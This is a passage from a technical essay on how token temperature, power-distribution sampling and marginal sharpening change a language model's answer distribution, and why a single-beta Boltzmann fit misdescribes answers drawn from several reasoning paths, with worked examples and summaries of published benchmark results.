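Only marginal sharpening acts on answers the way beta does in the Boltzmann model. If the value of an answer is ln m(a|x), then exp(beta × value) is m(a|x) raised to the power beta, and the log-odds between any two answers are proportional to beta. When the whole output is one token and each answer has only one token, all three operations are the same, which is why 1/T could serve as beta for one-token answers.

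### How token temperature can change the favourite answer

In the three-route example, routes 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and only route 1 usually ends in 18. At T = 0.5, tempering squares these probabilities to 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which rescale to 46.4%, 35.5% and 18.1%. Tempering also makes the final answer on each route almost certain. The share of answers that are 12 falls from 59.6% to 53.6%.

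At T = 0.25, route 1 accounts for 57.5% of runs and the answer 12 for 42.5%, so 18 is now the most common answer. The change happens at about T = 0.38, where route 1 reaches half of all runs.

Tempering favours the largest single route, which leads to 18, before the probabilities of the two routes to 12 are added together.

These figures assume that the model chooses among all three routes in one draw. It could also settle the matter in two steps, with exactly the same probabilities at T = 1. The share of 12 is then:

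| How the model settles on a route | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw among all three | 59.6% | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| First route 3 or not, then route 1 or 2 | 59.6% | 49.0% | 37.7% |
| First route 1 or not, then route 2 or 3 | 59.6% | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| For comparison: log-odds of the answers scaled by 1/T | 59.6% | 68.5% | 82.6% |

In the third row, the first draw practically decides the answer, so temperature acts almost like beta. In the second row, the routes to the answer 12 diverge early, so temperature acts on each route's probability separately. Predicting the answer distribution at T = 0.5 therefore requires knowing where in the text the choices occur, as well as the answer distribution and the probability of every route at T = 1.

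Lowering the temperature token by token does not always make the output more predictable. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example with two tokens. The first choice is split 51–49. The slightly likelier option leads to another 51–49 choice, and the other leads to a 99–1 choice. The total entropy is 1.55 bits at T = 1 and 1.52 at T = 0.5, but it returns to 1.55 at T = 0.1 because tempering has moved more runs to the branch with the uncertain second choice. It falls towards zero only at still lower temperatures. If we temper the joint distribution of both tokens instead, the entropy falls steadily.

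### Powers of whole outputs

The power distribution gives a complete output y the probability

π_α(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Σ_y' p(y'|x)^α

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed it as a way to get better reasoning out of a model without further training. They describe it as a common misconception that sampling at temperature 1/α produces this distribution.

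Their proof compares the weight each method gives to a candidate for the next token. The probability of token v is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete outputs that continue with v. Tempering raises that sum to a power, so v gets the weight

(Σ_r p(v, r))^α

where r runs over everything that could follow v. The power distribution raises each complete output to the power first and adds afterwards, which gives

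Σ_r p(v, r)^α

Suppose a token has probability 0.4 and α is 2. Tempering gives it a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, whatever text follows. The power distribution also gives it 0.16 if only one continuation is possible, but 0.08 if there are two equally likely continuations and 0.016 if there are ten. Under the power distribution, a token therefore loses weight when its probability is spread over many continuations.

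Karan and Du state the result without exceptions, but the two methods agree when every candidate's weight falls by the same factor. This happens in the three-route example if each route has only one possible text, because the same 98–2 split between answers follows every route. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to normalisation, since tempering normalises at every token and the power distribution is normalised only once. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the tempered ones multiplied by a factor for the possible continuations and then rescaled. The two are equal at the last token because nothing follows it.

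Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the gap. For any two candidates a and b for the next token,

(odds of a against b under the power distribution) / (odds under tempering) = exp((1 − α) × (H_α(a) − H_α(b)))

Here H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of the text that follows a:

H_α(a) = ln(Σ_r q_a(r)^α) / (1 − α)

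where q_a(r) is the probability of continuation r once the model has written a. Like ordinary entropy, it measures how widely the probability is spread. With N equally likely continuations it is ln N for every α. The formula follows from the two weights above. Each contains the token's own probability to the power α, which cancels, and what remains is the ratio of the two sums of q^α.

Since 1 − α is negative, the correction lowers the odds of the token with the more varied continuations. At α = 2, the sum of q² is the chance that two independent continuations of a token are identical word for word, and the correction to the odds is the ratio of these chances for the two tokens.

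Now suppose that the model, once on route 1, can phrase its reasoning in ten equally likely ways. This changes neither the probability of the route nor its answers. The Rényi entropy after route 1 rises by ln 10, so at α = 2 the power distribution cuts its odds against route 2 by a factor of ten, from 1.31 to 0.13. At α = 4 the factor is a thousand. The three operations then give these shares for the answer 12:

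| Operation | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tempering, with one wording of route 1 or ten | 59.6% | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| Power distribution, one wording | 59.6% | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| Power distribution, ten wordings | 59.6% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Marginal sharpening, one wording or ten | 59.6% | 68.5% | 82.6% |

With ten wordings, squaring the probabilities of whole outputs reduces the probability of the answer 18 to 8%, while token tempering leaves it at about 46%. The second figure assumes that the model picks the route first and the wording later. If it picked both in a single draw, token tempering would also give 8%. A real chain of thought has far more than ten possible wordings. At α = 2, twenty extra places where the model is equally likely to use either of two words would cut a route's odds by a factor of about a million. Differences in the number of possible wordings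 can therefore easily outweigh differences in the probability of the routes.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that the two methods can disagree almost completely, even on outputs of only two tokens. For example, suppose the first token is *b* ten times as often as *a*, and that *a* has one possible ending while *b* has 10,000 equally likely ones. At α = 2, the output starts with *a* about 1% of the time under tempering and 99% of the time under the power distribution.

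They also differ in the limit. As α grows, the power distribution concentrates on the most probable complete output, while per-token tempering approaches greedy decoding, which can miss that output. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls per-token tempering "myopic". With ten wordings of route 1, the most probable complete output takes route 2, ends in 12 and has a probability of 0.343. Greedy decoding takes route 1 and produces an output that ends in 18 and has a probability of 0.039.

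### What power samplers produce in practice

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible output. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so the sum cancels. Their program starts with a draft, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything after it at a low temperature. It then computes the ratio of the new version's probability to the old one's, each raised to the power α, and corrects for how likely the model is to propose each version. If the corrected ratio is at least 1, the program keeps the new version. Otherwise it keeps the new version with a probability equal to that ratio. The program extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens, attempts ten rewrites per block, and generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

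At α = 4, they report the following accuracies on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low token temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling beat a low token temperature for all three models, but the low temperature alone gave more than 60% of the improvement in each case. Tomihari and Sato repeated the comparison for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with four random seeds and found a smaller gap, 71.4% against 68.3%.

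Raising α improves accuracy only if correct outputs tend to be more probable than incorrect ones. Tomihari and Sato prove that the rate at which accuracy changes with α equals the covariance, under the power distribution, between an output being correct and the logarithm of its original probability. The same formula gives the change in any answer's share, so an answer gains as α rises if the texts that lead to it are more probable than the rest, whether or not it is right. As a check, they ran the sampler on a network with random weights, and the outputs became more probable but were all still wrong.

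It is doubtful whether these programs reach the power distribution. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu point out that a rewrite from a random position mostly changes details. If the first 50 tokens of a 1,000-token text set the proof strategy, only about one rewrite in twenty starts early enough to change it. They instead started rewrites where the model's uncertainty about the next token had just jumped, which improved accuracy.

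Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the existing samplers mostly search for probable text. They found that at high α, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepted almost only rewrites that raised the probability, and then got stuck. They also tested the method from *Power-SMC*, which grows many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly copies those with the largest weights. With 64 texts, the final population came from only six distinct openings. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) cites the same loss of diversity as the reason for designing a different sampler.

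A much cruder method did about as well as the parallel sampler. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 texts at a low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, kept copies of only the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method solved 70.0% of MATH500, compared with 70.6% for the parallel sampler and 63.1% for a low temperature alone.

They then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4%, its best score with any method. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6%, below the 46.6% it reached with the parallel sampler. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short outputs, because a short text's probability is a product of fewer factors below 1. The exact power distribution thus penalises answers that need long derivations, much as it penalises answers that can be worded in many ways.

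So the accuracy gains are weak evidence of how a given α changes an answer distribution. Much of the samplers' success may come from search, and the closest approximation to the power distribution helped only some models.

### Powers of the answer probabilities

Arzhantsev and colleagues, whose formula for m(a|x) the three-route example uses, object to the power distribution for a similar reason. It makes different derivations of the same answer compete, when they should count together as support for it. Marginal sharpening adds up the paths first:

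p_α(a|x) = m(a|x)^α / Σ_a' m(a'|x)^α

The probability of the answer 12 rises from 59.6% to 68.5% at α = 2 and to 82.6% at α = 4, the same values that doubling and quadrupling beta would give.

When α is a whole number K, there is a way to calculate the numerator from ordinary samples. Arzhantsev and colleagues multiply out the Kth power of the sum over paths and obtain

m(a|x)^K = E[ p(a|x, z_1) × p(a|x, z_2) × … × p(a|x, z_K) ]

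where z_1 to z_K are independent reasoning paths and E is the average over all the ways of drawing them. In words, m(a|x)^K is the chance that K separate runs all end in a.

This suggests a simple exact method. For K = 2, the method runs the model twice and returns the answer if both runs agree. If they disagree, it discards both and starts again. In the example, both runs give 12 with probability 0.355 and 18 with probability 0.163. They agree about half the time, and 68.5% of the agreed answers are 12. The method is impractical for large K, since 32 runs would all agree less than once in ten million attempts. It also fails for programs and proofs, where two runs almost never produce the same text.

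Arzhantsev and colleagues therefore use an approximation that writes a single answer with the help of many paths:

1. The model generates K × S reasoning paths, each stopping at the marker that ends the reasoning. The program sorts them into S groups of K.
2. For every candidate first token of the answer, the program multiplies together the probabilities the token has after each of the K paths in a group.
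3. It averages these products over the groups, rescales them to add up to 1, and draws a token.
4. It adds that token to the answer after every path and repeats the process. Groups that gave the answer so far a higher probability count for more in the next average.

A token scores well only if all K paths in a group support it, so the finished answer tends to be one that many paths agree on.

The first of two sources of error is a version of the problem with token tempering. The program rescales at every token of the answer and ignores how the choice of one token affects what can follow. This error disappears when the answer is a single token. To test how much it matters, Arzhantsev and colleagues tried a more compute-intensive correction on programming problems. Of the 62 problems where both versions produced usable code, the programs were identical in 41, differed only in names or imports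 in 15, and had the same logic in the other six.

The other error comes from using a limited number of paths. With K = 32, exact marginal sharpening would return 18 in the three-route example about once in 250,000 attempts. But with a single group of 32 paths, the product favours whichever answer most of those paths lead to, so the program would return 18 about 13% of the time. This is almost the same as a majority vote among 32 runs (14%, if ties are broken at random). The effective beta in this setting is therefore not K.

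The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on, and outputs of at most 8,192 tokens. Marginal sharpening used eight groups of four paths and voting used 32 runs:

| Model | Test | One run | Power sampling | Majority vote | Marginal sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 80.6% | 76.2% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HumanEval+ | 72.2% | 71.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
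| Qwen3-1.7B | LiveCodeBench | 22.7% | 23.4% | 22.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 70.9% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | HumanEval+ | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 26.6% | 30.3% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 84.5% | – | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | HumanEval+ | 84.0% | – | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 29.6% | – | 30.9% | 34.9% |

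HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench are programming tests. Power sampling was too slow to finish with the largest model, at more than four hours per prompt. (The paper's appendix gives 64.8% instead of 69.4% for power sampling with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. Both figures are below that of a single ordinary run.)

On programming, marginal sharpening beat voting in all six comparisons. Some of these leads are tiny. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so a 0.6-point lead is a single problem. The leads on LiveCodeBench are more convincing, at 3.5 to 4 points. Voting barely helps there because few of the 32 programs match exactly.

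On mathematics, plain voting stayed ahead, by two problems out of 500 for the largest model and eight for the smallest. Its lead was larger with shorter output limits. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 60.2% with voting and 52.8% with marginal sharpening. Arzhantsev and colleagues expected voting to do well on mathematics because the problems have few plausible answers and software can recognise when two expressions are equal.

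That second advantage points to a limit of marginal sharpening as they define it. The formula adds up reasoning paths, but it counts two ways of writing the same answer as separate answers. If half of the runs that reach 12 wrote "12" and the other half "12.0", then at α = 2 their combined share would be 52% instead of 68.5%. The exponent acts as beta on the answers only if each answer has one written form, or if the researcher merges equivalent forms before applying the exponent.

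For code, marginal sharpening is also much faster than power sampling. With Qwen3-4B on HumanEval+, it took about 3 minutes per problem at the longest setting, compared with 115 minutes for power sampling. With the total fixed at 32 paths, the split between K and S made little difference to accuracy on any of the three tests.

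## What happens to answers when the sampling temperature changes

Because the temperature setting acts on tokens, lowering it could make a model's favourite answer either more common or less common. If 1/T worked as a rationality parameter, only the first could happen. In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of an option's probability changes with beta at the rate

d ln P(a) / d beta = U(a) − Σ_b P(b) × U(b)

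which is the option's value minus the average value of the options chosen. The best option is always above that average, so its share rises steadily with beta. The average also rises with beta and eventually passes the value of every other option, so their shares may rise at first but must fall in the end.

Suppose a question has a favourite answer, a second answer worth 1 less, and 20 more answers worth 3 less than the favourite. With beta equal to 1/T, the shares are:

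| Temperature | Favourite | Second answer | The other 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 42.3% | 15.6% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 10.0% | 73.5% |

If the second answer is the right one, this chooser is most accurate at a temperature of about 0.8. The best temperature depends on the values, so a model can do best at different temperatures on different questions even if its answers follow a softmax with a single noise level. But it would be evidence against such a softmax if a favourite answer lost share as the temperature fell, or if an answer other than the greedy one appeared in more than half of the runs at some temperature.

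### Solving different problems at different temperatures

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and reasoning about what other people believe. For each question, they sampled one run at temperature zero and 1,024 runs at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Qwen3's long reasoning mode was probably off in the main runs, since the paper mentions switching it on only for a separate comparison.

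For the 4B model, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. But the set of problems that the models solved in at least one run seemed to depend on the temperature. Across the four models and five tests, pooling the runs from all temperatures raised the share of problems solved by an average of 7.3 percentage points over T = 0.6 alone. On the 2025 AIME, pooling raised the number of problems the 4B model solved from 18 to 22 out of 30.

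The pooled figure comes from twelve times as many runs, and the extra runs would solve more problems even if temperature had no effect. If a model gets a problem right on average once in 5,000 runs at every temperature, it has a 19% chance of solving it in 1,024 runs and a 91% chance in 12,288.

Wu and colleagues checked this only for the 4B model on the 2025 AIME. With 13,312 runs per problem at a single temperature, the model solved no more problems than with 1,024 runs, while mixing temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. That effect is much smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

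The check also depends on what counts as solved. On AIME problems that a model rarely got right, GPT-5 graded the reasoning and rejected correct answers it classified as lucky guesses. The extra runs at one temperature produced correct answers to more problems, but GPT-5 rejected all of those answers. They still count in an answer distribution, which includes lucky guesses.

The main example is an AIME problem that involves counting the zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π. The 4B model solved it in 2 of 1,024 runs at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Both successful runs reduced the problem to sin 5x = k/7 for whole numbers k, and no run at T = 0.9 did so.

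This could easily be chance. If the success rate is the same at both temperatures, two successes will fall in the same batch of 1,024 runs half the time. A count of zero is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29%, which is higher than the 0.20% observed at T = 0.7. If the rate were 1 in 1,024 at all twelve temperatures, we would expect about four of them to have no successes. The difference in method adds little evidence, because it is a further detail about the same two runs.

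Wu and colleagues also report that the best temperature varies from one AIME problem to another. Some of this variation must be noise, since the highest of twelve noisy estimates will fall at different temperatures for different problems even if temperature has no effect.

Orly and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving single temperatures and mixtures of temperatures the same total number of runs, up to 1,024 per question. They sampled some hard programming questions about 10,000 times or more at each temperature. For each fixed temperature, there was some number of runs at which the best mixture did about 10% better. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature to suit the number of runs. Splitting the runs evenly across temperatures, as in the Qwen3 experiment, did somewhat worse than a well-chosen single temperature.

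Suppose two hard questions have different best temperatures. Splitting the runs between those temperatures gives each question only half as many useful runs. The split therefore helps only if a compromise temperature would cut the success rate on each question to less than half of its best value. This is uncommon because the success rate on most questions changes little over a wide range of temperatures.

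The temperature range over which success stays above half its peak is narrower for harder questions, but how much narrower depends on the model. On MATH-500, the range shrank by 0.39 for every tenfold increase in difficulty for Qwen3-8B, but by only 0.05 for Mistral 7B. Orly and colleagues left out questions with a peak success rate below 0.1% because their estimates became unreliable below that level. The success rate in the AIME example is only about twice that cutoff.

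For nearly all the questions, the success rate either starts at 1 at temperature zero and falls as the temperature rises, or starts at 0, rises to a single peak and falls again. The Boltzmann model predicts the first pattern for the favourite answer and the second for a close rival. The curves are therefore consistent with the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the fitting method allows only one peak.

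The height of the peak is more informative. On the easy questions that a model fails only at temperature zero, the right answer may well appear in more than half of the runs just above zero, which would be evidence against the softmax. Mathematics is the best place to check this because equivalent answers can be merged.

### Average accuracy between zero and one

The flat average in the Qwen3 experiment matches an older result. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, ten attempts at each of 100 multiple-choice questions. They found no significant change in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1 for any model. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question version, with the same overall result.

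Success rates on individual questions changed with temperature, but the changes largely cancelled out in the average. In the 1,000-question version, two of the ten subject exams showed significant differences, which Renze and Guven traced to temperature zero. At that setting, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right on all ten attempts or on none, while higher temperatures gave more mixed results.

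Under the Boltzmann model, average accuracy can stay the same when the temperature changes. For questions with two possible answers, a success rate of 60% at T = 1 rises to 100% at T = 0, and a success rate of 40% falls to zero. If a test has equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average stays at 50%. On a test where the right answer is usually the most likely one, accuracy should rise as the temperature falls, unless most success rates are already close to 100%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to check whether 1/T acts as beta.

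Newer models also show little change. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. An answer had to give both versions to receive full credit. They ran four open models at T = 0 and T = 1 with all other settings fixed. The share of full-credit answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, or five questions, and none of the changes was significant.

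The significance test compares how many questions changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right, so it would not detect a hundred changes in each direction. The result shows that T = 1 does not make these models worse at recalling facts, but it does not show that they gave the same answers at both settings.

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with one reply per problem at each setting. With its reasoning mode on, it solved:

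| Prompt | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 21 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| "Solve this step by step" added | 21 | 21 | 20 | 23 |

They conclude that the two prompts work best at different temperatures. But with 39 problems, a score near 55% has a standard error of about three problems, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst scores in the table, so the data are consistent with temperature having no effect.

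They also report that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6 at T = 0 and by 14.3 at T = 1. The multiplier grew almost entirely because the number of correct replies without reasoning fell from 7 to 3 out of 78. With reasoning, the number rose from 42 to 43.

### Temperature as a crude dial for spread

A higher temperature usually makes the answers more varied, even where accuracy hardly changes. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared T = 0.2 with T = 1 for four models on grade-school mathematics problems. As each model reasoned, they measured the effective number of answers it might still give, defined as the exponential of the entropy of the answer distribution. Two equally likely answers count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

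On average, the effective number of answers was larger at the higher temperature, and the probabilities of the answers fluctuated more during the reasoning. The effect on accuracy differed between models. These averages cover only four models and one set of problems, but they are what one would expect if raising the temperature lowered beta.

Raising the temperature therefore usually makes answers more varied, at least within the range where the model still writes sensible text. But there is no fixed conversion from temperature to beta, and a measurement at one temperature does not determine the answer distribution at another.

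The Qwen3 experiment shows one reason for this. Wu and colleagues measured the average entropy of the next token, calculated from the model's scores before dividing them by T. This entropy rose with temperature, so temperature affects more than the draw of each token. A higher temperature leads to more unlikely tokens, which become part of the model's input and make its next predictions less certain.

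In the Boltzmann model, changing beta leaves the values alone, whereas changing the sampling temperature also changes the later scores.

On problems the model could often solve, entropy rose much faster with temperature in runs that ended in a wrong answer than in runs that ended in a right one. The same temperature change can thus have quite different effects on different reasoning paths for the same problem.

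### High temperatures and truncation

At high temperatures, models stop giving sensible answers. Renze and Guven found that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped quickly above T = 1 and reached zero at about T = 1.6, where its text was incoherent. Very high temperatures therefore do not make a model choose at random among the options, as a Boltzmann chooser with a beta of zero would. Random choice would still get at least a fifth of the questions right on average, since each question had no more than five options.

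The temperature at which the text breaks down depends on the truncation rule. Top-p, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set combined probability such as 90%. Most software applies the truncation rule after the temperature has flattened the probabilities.

Suppose that at T = 1 one token has a probability of 95% and the other 5% is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. Top-p at 90% then keeps only the most likely token. At T = 2, that token's probability falls to 1.4%, and top-p keeps nearly 90,000 tokens, almost all of them nonsense in that context. If the software applies top-p before the temperature, only the most likely token is left at any temperature.

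Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 open models with different truncation rules. In texts from ten of these models, the median number of tokens that top-p kept per step rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. Another rule, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Changing the temperature scales the gaps between scores and their standard deviation equally, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

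The choice of sampling rule made little difference at T = 1 but a large difference at higher temperatures. On a programming test with Qwen3.8-27B in its reasoning mode, accuracy was 61% to 64% with every rule at temperatures up to 1. At T = 1.3, accuracy fell to 51% with top-p (p = 0.95) but stayed at 63% with top-nσ and three other rules. On recent competition mathematics problems at T = 1.3, six models averaged 40.2% with top-nσ and 27.4% with top-p. The 9B version of Qwen3.5, working as an agent to fix real software bugs at T = 2, resolved 51 of 100 issues with top-nσ and none with top-p.

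HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, three widely used programs for running language models, apply temperature before truncation by default, but llama.cpp does the reverse. The same model at the same temperature can therefore give very different answer distributions, so a study that reports only the temperature has not fully specified how it sampled its answers.

### Fixed settings and temperature zero

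Researchers can't always change the sampling temperature of commercial reasoning models. In 2025, OpenAI's API rejected any temperature other than the default for its o-series reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not allow changes while extended thinking was on. DeepSeek's API accepted a temperature for its reasoning model but ignored it. These rules vary between models and may have changed since.

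If an interface does not apply the temperature setting, an experiment will find no effect of temperature, even if changing it would affect the model's answers. One can check this by sending the same prompt many times at T = 0 and at T = 1. The replies at T = 0 should be nearly identical.

Where users can set the temperature, setting it to zero can be a poor way to study what a model prefers. Zero temperature corresponds to a beta of infinity, which describes a perfectly rational chooser, but greedy decoding can still follow a poor line of reasoning or get stuck in a loop. Salah and Muneer note that DeepSeek recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 reasoning model to prevent endless repetition. Pan and colleagues followed recommended settings for their main results, using T = 1 for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, and T = 0.6 for OLMo.

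Temperature zero also hides how divided a model's reasoning is. In the three-route example, a researcher who saw only greedy runs that follow route 1 would conclude that the model always prefers 18.

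## Why a likelihood with one noise scale misdescribes the answers

An evaluator who samples many answers at an ordinary temperature can see how divided a model is, but must still estimate the model's values or abilities from the counts. Evaluators usually fit the Boltzmann-rational model, with one beta for all questions and runs, and treat the fitted numbers as a description of the model that gave the answers. This gives a likelihood with a single noise scale, which assumes that log-odds measure gaps in value, that higher stakes make choices more consistent, that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the others, and that one beta suits every question. All four assumptions can fail if the answers come from several reasoning paths.

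### What the fit responds to

Suppose the evaluator knows the values, for example because a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Reverdy and Leonard give the log-likelihood to maximise. For the answers a_1 to a_n it is

ℓ(beta) = Σ_k [ beta × U(a_k) − ln Σ_b exp(beta × U(b)) ]

where k runs over the answers and b over the options for each question. The curve has a single peak, so software finds it easily. At the peak, the average value of the answers the model gave equals the average value the formula predicts.

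The answers affect this formula only through the sum of their values. Two sets of answers to the same questions therefore get the same beta if their average value is the same, however differently the answers are spread over questions and runs. Reverdy and Leonard show that the estimate approaches the true beta as data accumulate, but this assumes that a true beta exists. If it doesn't, the method still returns a number. (One exception, which Helzner points out, is a chooser that picks the best option every time. The likelihood then rises with beta forever.)

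Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) report a case of this from their own work in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They fitted beta, which they call λ, to language models playing games, and first reported a value of 1.10 for the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They later found that the model had returned an empty answer in 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, usually because it had used up its token limit on reasoning. Their software had recorded each empty answer as a defection. They withdrew the estimate because it mostly reflected how the software handled empty answers.

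Often the values are unknown too. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated how GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 weigh different mistakes in medical diagnosis. For each patient, the model diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate conversation, it gave the probability that the patient was ill. Yamin and colleagues fixed the noise scale at 1 and found the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that made the decisions most likely. Larger penalties with more noise would fit equally well, so they report only ratios, such as how much worse it is to miss an illness than to diagnose one wrongly. With one decision per patient, the noise term has to cover differences between patients that the penalties leave out, as well as differences between runs.

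### A 60–40 split may not mean near-indifference

In the three-route example, the fitted gap is 0.389 in favour of 12, but the log-odds on each route are 3.89 either for or against 12. The two descriptions make different predictions about what would change the model's answers.

Suppose that 12 and 18 are labels for two gambles, and that an experimenter raises the value of 18 by adding a bonus. Suppose also that the last step of every route takes the bonus fully into account. The share of 12 is then:

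| Bonus added to 18 | One gap of 0.389 | Three routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 0.389 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 57.1% |
| 2.29 | 13.0% | 50.0% |

On the three routes, evening out the split takes almost six times the small bonus the evaluator would expect, because nearly every run already strongly favors one answer when it reaches the last step.

The same is true of McFadden's commuters. If each commuter is certain of their choice, a slightly cheaper ticket may persuade hardly anyone to switch, even when the population is split 60–40. A split across commuters, or across runs of a model, doesn't show that each commuter or run is undecided.

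### When the reasoning ignores the stakes

Doubling every value doubles a Boltzmann chooser's log-odds, which would raise the share of 12 from 59.6% to 68.5%. But the result of a route may not depend on the size of the prizes. For instance, a route might involve comparing only the worst outcomes of the two gambles, and doubling every prize doesn't change which of those is better. If none of the three routes depends on prize size, the share stays at 59.6%.

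Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that beta is measured in units of one over payoff, so when the choices stay the same, multiplying all payoffs by some factor divides the estimate by that factor. An evaluator who fits beta separately at each level of stakes will therefore find that it halves when the stakes double, and might conclude that the model is more careless when more is at stake, although its choices have not changed.

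Using one beta for both levels leads to a different mistake. Suppose the gap in value is 1 in half of the runs and 10 in the other half, and the share of answer 12 is 59.6% in both. The best single beta, about 0.042, predicts a share of 51% at low stakes and 60% at high stakes. The model would appear almost insensitive to small prizes and somewhat sensitive to large ones.

In Foster's game experiment, a tenfold increase in the base prize moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Some individual conditions changed by more, but without a trend. This fits reasoning that ignores the scale of the prizes, but two things weaken the evidence. First, many of the shares were close to 50% or 100% at the lowest prize, where a softmax also predicts little change. Second, the prizes were hypothetical, and Foster notes that in human lottery experiments, raising hypothetical prizes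 leaves risk aversion unchanged, while raising real ones increases it. A better test would use choices that a model makes 60% to 80% of the time on a single version of the prompt.

### A new answer that draws on one route

The odds between 12 and 18 can change when a third answer, 15, becomes available. In the earlier version of this example, 15 replaced 12 completely on route 3. Almost the same thing happens if every route obeys independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

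Suppose runs on routes 1 and 2 never end in 15. On route 3, 98% of runs end in 15, and the other 2% are divided between 12 and 18 in the old ratio of 49 to 1. The odds between 12 and 18 are then unchanged on every route. The totals are:

| Answer | Before | After, if IIA held overall | After, summed over routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 59.6% | 45.0% | 35.6% |
| 18 | 40.4% | 30.5% | 39.9% |
| 15 | – | 24.5% | 24.5% |

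The odds of 12 against 18 fall from 1.48 to 0.89. An evaluator who fits each list separately, with beta at 1, would find 12 worth 0.389 more than 18 on the first list and 0.115 less on the second. The model's preference between the two options would seem to have reversed, although the options are unchanged.

IIA requires a new option to take from the others in proportion to their shares, so 15 should have taken about ten percentage points from 18. It took only half a point, because route 3 had rarely led to 18.

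The red-bus/blue-bus problem, which Rajput and colleagues trace to a counterexample by the economist Gérard Debreu, has the same structure. If a new red bus takes half of the blue bus's passengers and none of the car's, the odds of the car against the blue bus double, but under IIA they would stay the same.

A transport planner can anticipate the problem because two buses are obviously similar. A reasoning model's answers, such as 12 and 15, need not be similar. They compete because the same line of reasoning can lead to either, which the evaluator can't see from the list of options.

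### One beta for easy and hard questions

Suppose a test has two options per question, and a model is right 99% of the time on half the questions and 1% of the time on the rest. If a right answer has a value of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average value is 0.5. The formula predicts that average only when beta is 0, so the evaluator would conclude that the model answers at random.

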